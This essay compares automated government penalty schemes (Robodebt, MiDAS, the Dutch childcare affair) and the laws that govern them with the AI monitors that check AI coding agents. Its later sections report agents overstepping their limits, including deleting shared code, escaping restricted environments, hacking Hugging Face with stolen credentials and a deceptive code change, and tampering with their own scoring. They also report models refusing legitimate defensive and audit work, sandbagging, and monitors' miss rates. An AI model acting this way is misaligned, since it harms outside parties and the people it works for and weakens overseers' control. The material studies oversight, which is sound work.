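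Findings about those officials changed as more evidence came out. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission then made thousands of documents public. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred several officials for civil and criminal prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

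Two of the people affected used the new documents to try to reopen the case, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled again, and in June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Some of that money can go to people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the officials had deliberately or recklessly broken the law.

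The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. It recommends that the benefits agency bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. It also recommends that agencies that automate decisions publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The recommendation on tribunal rulings may be the most useful, because Robodebt's managers, like Meta with the Colombian police cartoon, lost case after case without fixing the rule.

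### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar shortcut and then treated the result as evidence of fraud. If an employer had not itemised a worker's weekly pay, the agency's MiDAS software, launched in October 2013, divided the quarter's earnings equally across its 13 weeks, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Someone who had worked for five weeks and then claimed benefits for eight therefore appeared to have worked while claiming.

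MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional falsehood or omission, but the software could not establish intent. If the person did not reply within 10 to 14 days, it found fraud by default. It also found fraud if they ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for thinking they were entitled to benefits, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose.

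Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of past claims and posted questions to online accounts that people no longer had reason to open. The emails they received only asked them to check their accounts and didn't mention fraud, and the software kept sending letters to addresses where earlier ones had been returned. The penalty for an overpayment of $500 or more was four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, got a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

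People trying to correct a mistake had trouble reaching a person. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, when it adopted MiDAS, and left more than 90% of helpline calls unanswered. The state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million.

People often describe MiDAS as 93% wrong. That figure comes from an early review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state's full review, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed:

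| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received too much money but had not intended to defraud anyone. They may have owed the overpayment, but not a penalty four times its size. Only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals, so appeals left tens of thousands of wrong findings in place.

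Reviewers reversed 44% of the cases that had gone to an investigator. That was about half the rate for the other cases, which may have been different kinds of cases, but it is still terrible. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review, gave the reasons for reversing cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged the person's wages over a quarter, and the staff who looked at the cases had accepted the same bad inference as the software.

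Agency staff could carry out every step of a MiDAS case except generating the questionnaire. When they decided a case, they followed the same "logic trees" as the software, in which each answer, or a failure to answer, led to a fixed result. Gilman and others write that no human took part in MiDAS's findings, but the people suing the agency dropped that claim once they had seen the evidence.

The agency had automated partly to remove its employees' discretion. One contractor recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance may have let some fraud go unpunished, but it also protected people who had made honest mistakes.

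Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after a lawsuit and federal pressure. The US Department of Labor later found that the state had violated federal law by deciding intent without staff involvement and estimating wages by averaging. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and in 2017 its legislature required human involvement in fraud findings. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, many of whom had by then waited nearly nine years.

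### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority adopted an automated system to look for fraud in childcare benefits. A biased risk score selected the suspects, and a harsh repayment rule then ruined many of them. According to Gilman, the system associated fraud with low incomes and ethnic minorities and used data on whether applicants had a second nationality.

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs. For years the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. A family that had received €9,000 and could not prove it had paid €300 of its own share might have to repay all of it. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

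The authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud. Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why they were suspected or which documents were missing, and their challenges took a long time. Gilman attributes the vast majority of the accusations to administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting. More than 1,600 children went into foster care, though some might have gone anyway. A parliamentary inquiry criticised officials for assuming that 80% of recipients were fraudsters, and the government resigned in January 2021.

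Officials examined many of these files, and judges heard some of the appeals. But the officials often did not know why the system had selected a family, and both they and the judges applied the all-or-nothing rule. With better software, officials would have accused fewer innocent families, but they would still have sent a ruinous bill to a family with one missing receipt. When a rule is this severe, lawmakers need to reconsider the penalty before anyone automates the search for violations.

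### When silence counts as guilt

All three governments made suspects disprove a suspicion. Asking for an explanation is reasonable, because a claimant often has the payslip that would settle the matter. But Australia and Michigan also treated a missing reply as confirmation, when it may be no evidence at all. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fraud after silence = odds before × (share of fraudsters who stay silent / share of innocent people who stay silent).

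If 80% of both groups never see the letter, the ratio is 1, so a lack of response isn't evidence either way. Michigan's reviewers eventually overturned every fraud finding based on a failure to respond. An agency that gets no answer should ask the employer for the weekly wages or try to reach the person another way.

All three also demanded or took money before anyone had properly examined the accusation. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 from Michigan in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency seized his tax refund in June 2015, before reviewing the information he had sent, and declared its findings void in September. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held four to three that people in his position could recover damages from the state if they proved their allegations. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature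 could create such a right, and the third would have refused damages under an earlier test.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008), five years before MiDAS. American law has one set of safeguards for making rules, such as public notice and comment, and another for deciding individual cases, such as hearings. Citron argued that automated systems do both jobs at once without either set of safeguards. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software without a vote or public debate.

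Citron proposed that systems record which rules they applied to each person, that agencies test their software, and that hearing officers who rely on a computer's decision explain why. In Michigan, a record of the rules would have exposed the averaging, and having to justify it might have led someone to notice that an average proves nothing about a particular week. But hearing officers can only correct the cases that reach them, so testing the software is probably the most important of the three proposals.

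### What European law reserves for people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are contracts that need automated decisions, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A country can therefore let a machine impose a penalty, but only under a law that includes safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

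Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having one company compute a score and another make the formal decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

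This ruling is sensible, because otherwise the lender could avoid responsibility by saying that it only relied on a score, and the bureau by saying that it only supplied one. The ruling could also matter for enforcement, since a company that sells fraud scores or sanctions alerts, as TransUnion did, may be responsible for what its customers do with them. But the court did not say how often a lender must depart from the scores before it no longer counts as relying on them strongly.

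The Digital Services Act allows online platforms to use software alone to remove a post or close an account. If the user complains, however, the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. The smallest companies are exempt.

The law does not clearly require platforms to have a person read every complaint, but a large platform could afford to. Facebook received about 6 million appeals over posts and accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, about 33,000 a day. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 140 eight-hour shifts a day. Two minutes may be too short for a difficult case, and the reviewers would need to know many languages, but the cost is small for a company of Meta's size.

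Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

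These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in 2025 and lawmakers agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because human oversight often fails, the extra time would be best used to test whether overseers can do what Article 14 requires.

The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22, however, covers automated processing of any kind. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt shouldn't rely on a law about AI, since very simple software can do as much damage as AI can.

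### Britain's looser rule

Britain moved away from the EU's approach when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

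This relies less on prior approval and more on appeals. It is reasonable where mistakes are rare, minor and easy to notice, as with many small fines. It would have protected the people MiDAS accused less well, because most of them did not appeal.

The British law is clearer than Article 22 about which decisions are solely automated. It defines them as decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not count. Organisations must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to predict or evaluate someone's characteristics). But the law doesn't define what makes involvement meaningful, and it allows a minister to decide this by regulation for particular kinds of cases.

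### How American courts weigh a hearing

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said that courts should weigh three things when deciding how much process is due: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake and how much another safeguard would help; and what that safeguard would cost the government. The court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before a hearing, because the government already gathered written medical evidence and he could get a full hearing and back payments later.

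The test can be roughly expressed as a calculation. Let e be the share of penalties that are wrong, c the share of those mistakes that a prior review would correct, L the loss to a wrongly penalised person and k the cost of a review. Then the review is worthwhile if

ecL > k.

If a review would catch half of all mistakes, reviewing demands as large as the $19,910 Michigan sought from Bauserman would prevent an average loss of about $100 per demand, even if only 1% were wrong. That would pay for some of an official's time. At 85%, the reversal rate in the computer-decided cases, the average loss prevented would be almost $8,500. For a $40 speeding fine with a 1% error rate, it would be 20 cents, so an appeal afterwards is probably enough. Using the full sum overstates the loss for someone who soon gets the money back and understates it for someone who is evicted in the meantime. Courts don't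 do this arithmetic, but it explains why the same automated system might need human review for one penalty and not for another.

Yet victims can lose in court even when a penalty seems to fail this test badly. In 2023 a federal appeals court considered claims by Cahoo and three others against two of the Michigan agency's supervisors. The court noted in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw) that these four had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. The agency had sent them notices and offered several levels of appeal, and it collected money only months or years later. The court held that the supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and it did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional.

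This is somewhat reasonable, since officials can't be expected to predict every ruling. But the court gave a lot of weight to appeal rights that few people used. Under the Mathews test, a court should ask how many mistakes the appeals corrected.

### How much must a person do?

None of these rules sets a minimum amount of time, evidence or independence for the human reviewer. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. That rules out a clerk who signs whatever the computer produces. It is less clear whether it rules out someone who could change the result but almost never does, because the machine may usually be right.

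Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that a team of employees had examined the cases. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as enough human involvement. Two years later the court of appeal disagreed. It found the employees' involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or were qualified to judge. The appeal court's approach seems better, because only the company can produce that evidence.

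Michigan's full review attributed 40,195 of 62,784 findings, or 64%, to a computer program. Yet for the lawsuit that ended the automatic findings, the agency had estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might have been automatic. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of an automatic finding, although neither source explains the gap. If an employee's click is enough to make a decision count as human, an agency can reclassify most of its automated decisions without changing any outcome.

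A better test would be what the person could have changed. An agency could record what evidence the reviewer saw beyond the machine's output, how long they spent on the case and whether they had the power to reject the result. A Michigan employee who followed the logic tree to a finding of fraud could not consider whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone. Michigan's 2017 requirement of human involvement would do little good if that employee's work satisfied it. The same work would probably not satisfy the British test, unless a minister decided otherwise.

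## How do AI systems now monitor and stop other AI systems?

Some AI monitors now block other AI systems' actions before they run, as in Anthropic's coding agent. Others alert staff soon after something suspicious happens, as in OpenAI's system for the agents its own staff use. AI monitors also search old records for misbehaviour nobody noticed at the time, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well models do this. In all three arrangements, the AI monitor decides nearly every case alone.

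| Arrangement | When the monitor acts | What the machine decides alone | What reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | Before an action runs | Whether to allow or block the action | Sessions with 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring (March 2026) | Soon afterwards | Which sessions are suspicious, and how severe each case is | Cases of moderate severity or higher |
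| Hall and Thompson's audit | Long afterwards | Which records appear to show misbehaviour | The flagged records |

Often the hardest part for a monitor is working out what the user has allowed, because people rarely write it down.

### Blocking an action before it runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for its user's approval before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, an AI monitor makes most of those decisions instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor is mainly meant to catch agents that go too far while trying to help. One agent at the company deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to make changes to a live database.

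Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The agent can always read and search files, since that changes nothing, and it can run specific commands that the user has approved in advance. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because version-control software lets programmers see and undo the changes. Everything else goes to the monitor, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Many users had set up advance approvals so broad that nearly any command would have skipped the monitor, and auto mode ignores those approvals.

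The monitor gets the user's messages and the exact actions the agent has requested. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving an action. It also withholds the results of earlier actions, which might contain hostile text from a web page. As a result, if the agent wants to cancel "job abc123", the monitor can't tell whether that ID came from a real list or the agent made it up. When Anthropic tried including everything, the monitor did worse on overreaching actions. A version that got only the agent's actions missed the fewest of these, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

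More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion or switching off security logs. The monitor compares each action with these rules, checks for exceptions and then decides whether the user authorised it. Anthropic could write the rules in advance, but authorisation is a standard that has to be judged in each case.

Each action that reaches the monitor first goes through a fast filter, which gives a yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported these error rates:

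| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 1 in 1,000 checked actions overreaches. Out of a million actions, the fast filter alone would stop 934 of the 1,000 overreaching ones, along with about 85,000 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 830 overreaching actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would still be mistakes. Adding the slower stage would let through about 100 more overreaching actions but avoid about 81,000 wrongful blocks. This seems a good trade, because users who kept running into wrongful blocks would probably switch the monitor off.

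The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

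### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer route rather than work around the block, so a mistaken block usually leads to only one extra attempt. But each retry also gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and returns control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

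At a 0.4% false-positive rate, about 5,000 checks of harmless actions would produce 20 blocks, so a very long session could reach the higher limit without any misconduct. Three unrelated mistakes would almost never occur in a row, so three consecutive blocks more likely mean that the agent and the monitor interpret the user's wishes differently, and the user is the right person to settle that.

An agent can also pass work to helper agents. The monitor checks the assignment before the helper starts, because from then on the assignment will look like a request from the user. When the helper finishes, the monitor checks the helper's record, but if it finds a problem, it only attaches a warning to the results.

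Users can authorise many of the actions that the monitor would otherwise block, but by August 2026 Anthropic had designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add its own absolute bans, which work like the "never" rules in Yan's experiment.

### Does auto mode prevent harm in practice?

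In Anthropic's field data from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where a 7 might be deleting rows from a live database. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the data are hard to interpret.

The percentages depend on how readily Anthropic's safety systems flag each kind of session. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode do serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the number of harmful sessions is the same. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing harmful sessions as a share of all sessions in each mode.

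Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block. It treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but the evidence is weak because a session in which the monitor checks 25 harmless actions would have nearly a 10% chance of a wrongful block.

A test of hijacking attempts also shows little about how much the monitor helps. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 720 times to make each of three Claude models follow hostile instructions hidden in material they read, and never succeeded in auto mode. But even without a monitor, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no room to improve it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more informative test, using attacks designed to find the monitor's weaknesses. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic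 strengthened it.

By 12 November 2026, auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that other software starts still begin with manual approval.

### Why outside tests found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found that it let through 81% of unsafe actions, nearly five times Anthropic's figure. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. Many requests were vague, and the things the agent was allowed to change sat beside very similar things it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when some of those jobs belonged to a colleague.

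Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and someone had noticed each of them, so they were probably more blatant. Ji and colleagues accept that the two rates aren't comparable and don't present theirs as a correction of Anthropic's.

Part of the difference comes from what the monitor checks. Of the 253 actions in the test, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check, and these accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. But the monitor also did badly on the 160 actions it checked, missing 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocking 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%). The safe and unsafe labels are a little uncertain because an AI model assigned them, and a person who rechecked 50 agreed with 44.

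Higher stakes made the monitor raise more alarms but didn't make it much better at telling real problems from harmless behavior. Its miss rate fell from 88% on low-impact systems to 75% on high-impact ones, while its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 35%.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November retest that largely explains these results. The retest gave the same tasks to newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own monitor. The agents attempted 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of those broke a rule that neither the user nor any earlier result had stated. In one task, for example, the user asked an agent to delete old files for certain tickets without specifying whose, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

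The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which owner and which part of the system it covered, and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| Monitor | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
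| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the monitors had to fill in parts of the rule that nobody had written, much like the West Point students who had to turn a speed limit into software. Their judgments also varied from one run to the next. Claude Code's monitor judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Switching to a stronger model didn't solve this. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

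Giving the monitor the results of the agent's earlier actions helped only when the limits were clear. In a common test across several models, it slightly increased misses under the original requests, from 58% to 62%, but reduced them from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated. Anthropic's decision to withhold those results therefore looks sensible when users are vague but likely to cause more misses when they are precise. However, Yang and colleagues didn't put hostile text in the results, and Anthropic withholds them mainly to protect against such text.

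Another weakness of Codex's monitor is that it can approve actions it rates as poorly authorised. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, and approved 16 of them, nearly always with a rationale that mentioned that they were small or could be undone. This discretion may be reasonable, like a police officer's with a driver barely over the limit, but the user should decide whether the monitor has it.

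Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the monitors. In 384 reruns of the full tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted anything out of scope. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These gains are probably an upper bound, because the researchers wrote the limits from the answer key and ordinary users will forget some of them. Still, if a sentence from the user can prevent most overreach, an agent should ask for one before it starts.

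### Alerting staff after the act

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most capable model at the time, to read whole sessions, including the agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic's monitor never gets. It covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

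IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity cases to safety and security staff. Many of these cases came from employees who were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, serious problems such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden goal.

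That is about seven cases a day, compared with the 7,400 that Queensland's contractor reviews, so OpenAI's staff could give each one proper attention. But a low number of alerts could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things. OpenAI's best evidence against missed cases is that the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported separately. That is somewhat reassuring, but employees can report only what they notice, and Anthropic's 52 cases have the same limitation.

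In this arrangement, the monitor alone decides that a session is harmless, and people investigate what it flags. The monitor doesn't stop anything, so it can't prevent an agent from deleting a database in the first minute. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for real-time checks grows with the stakes, how hard an action is to undo and how much freedom the agent has. By those criteria, alerts after the act are suited to catching mistakes that people can still reverse and to learning what agents tend to do.

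OpenAI has since given its monitors the power to stop agents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in the summer the company paused internal use of a model built to work for very long periods, because it had taken unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. Before restoring access, the company added a monitor that considers a session as a whole, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

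This is a hold followed by flag review, and it prevents much more than a late alert does. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the remaining misses low-severity. But the user who reviews the hold also wants the work finished, and may be too quick to call it a false alarm. It would be safer for someone else to decide on the most serious holds, as the safety staff did in March.

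OpenAI went further in August, after its agents broke out of restricted environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Under the new procedure, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or test. The rule covers training and testing in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools, and all tool use by the company's Astra model, according to TechSpot.

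Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause. Michigan also acted on unresolved suspicion when it treated silence as proof of fraud, but it imposed ruinous penalties. Pausing a training run delays OpenAI's work and costs it money, but staff can lift the pause as soon as they have an answer, so it is reasonable to require much less evidence. The remaining weakness is that an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the first detection.

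OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in late October, describes four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Like the tiers that Allen and Hatfield proposed for sanctions screening, these layers presumably reserve resource-intensive checks for the few cases that need them. OpenAI also audits samples of current traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. By the time of publication, the monitoring also covered some external customers' use, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026).

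OpenAI says that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That seems affordable for a company that has just had a serious incident, but a competitor that skips the monitoring would have a cost advantage.

### Auditing the records

The Hugging Face hack also showed why people need AI to audit other AI systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and had about 1,300 transcripts to go through, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that its AI auditors might have made errors it hadn't caught, partly because one model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was auditing.

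Hall and Thompson tested how far such auditors can be trusted. They had several models judge records of AI models doing METR's test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the records for misbehaviour in 2025. The auditors included GPT-5, which METR had originally tested, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do).

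The sandbagging figure is less reliable as a guide to real cases. Researchers typically produced the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing that instruction from its reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave quite different traces. Some of the reward hacking was also easy to spot. Every auditor caught one case in which a model had tampered with its own scoring and explained the plan in its written reasoning.

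A 5% false-positive rate is tolerable for a few hundred records but not for a million. If an auditor catches 80% of misbehaviour, the results for a million records depend mainly on the base rate:

| Records with misbehaviour | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

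OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would imply misbehaviour in about 3–4% of the records. Serious misbehaviour is presumably much rarer among ordinary users, so the ratio would be much worse for them.

The false-alarm rate of OpenAI's internal monitoring must be far below 5%. At 5%, 20 million sessions would produce about a million false alarms, but the company reported around 1,000 moderate alerts in total. Its monitor may be more accurate, or OpenAI may have set a much stricter threshold and accepted more misses. OpenAI could show which by publishing the miss rate at the threshold it uses.

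An AI auditor may also refuse the task. Hall and Thompson tried to include Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to judge the records. Changing the instructions would probably have prevented this, but Hall and Thompson kept the original wording so that their results would be comparable with METR's. In auto mode a refusal leads to a block, which is at least a safe default, but in an audit it leaves the record unreviewed, so somebody has to notice and send it to another model or a person.

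Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't seem good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to read every flag. If q is the share of records that the auditor flags, d the share of real cases it catches and f its false-positive rate, then

share of records with misbehaviour = (q − f) / (d − f).

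If an auditor catches 80% of the records that contain misbehaviour, wrongly flags 5% of those that don't, and flags 6.5% of all records, then 2% of the records contain misbehaviour. This estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were really 4%, the same flags would imply 3.3%. People therefore still have to judge a random sample of the records carefully, and repeat this whenever the auditor or the agents change.

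## What changes when the monitored party is an AI system?

Stopping an AI agent by mistake usually does much less harm than fining an innocent driver, so a machine can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Automating the first response also makes sense because agents work faster than people can review them and copy each other's violations. But an AI monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, and when an agent harms an outsider, the outsider may never find out.

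### What a wrongful stop costs

A wrongly fined driver loses money and perhaps a licence. A wrongly blocked agent usually just tries another way, and assuming the agent has no interests of its own, the only loss is its user's time. Let p be the chance that an action is a violation, H the harm a violation would do, and C the cost of stopping a harmless action. Stopping the action is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

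p > C / (C + H).

Suppose an action might destroy data worth $10,000. If wrongly blocking it wastes $1 of somebody's time, the monitor should block it whenever the chance of a violation is above about 1 in 10,000. If wrongly suspending the agent leaves a small firm idle at a cost of $5,000, the monitor should suspend the agent only when the chance is above 1 in 3.

An AI system can also refuse people when they most need its help. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's best models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). The models refused because, as Hugging Face put it, their safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". The mistaken refusal did limited damage because Hugging Face switched to a model from the Chinese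 firm Z.ai, but another victim might not have had an alternative ready.

Suspending an AI system can affect far more people than blocking a single action. In June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, which presumably also interrupted work unrelated to hacking. The argument that errors do little harm therefore supports letting machines block single actions, but it is a weak argument for letting them suspend a system that many people rely on.

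### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

A police officer who checks a speed camera's photograph is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the camera. But an AI monitor may run on the same model as the agent it is checking, or on one with similar training, so it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the use of AI analysts to investigate the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. AI analysts read most of the transcripts, which Semafor compares in length to 10,000 novels. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved.

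METR warned that its analysts adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, the agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

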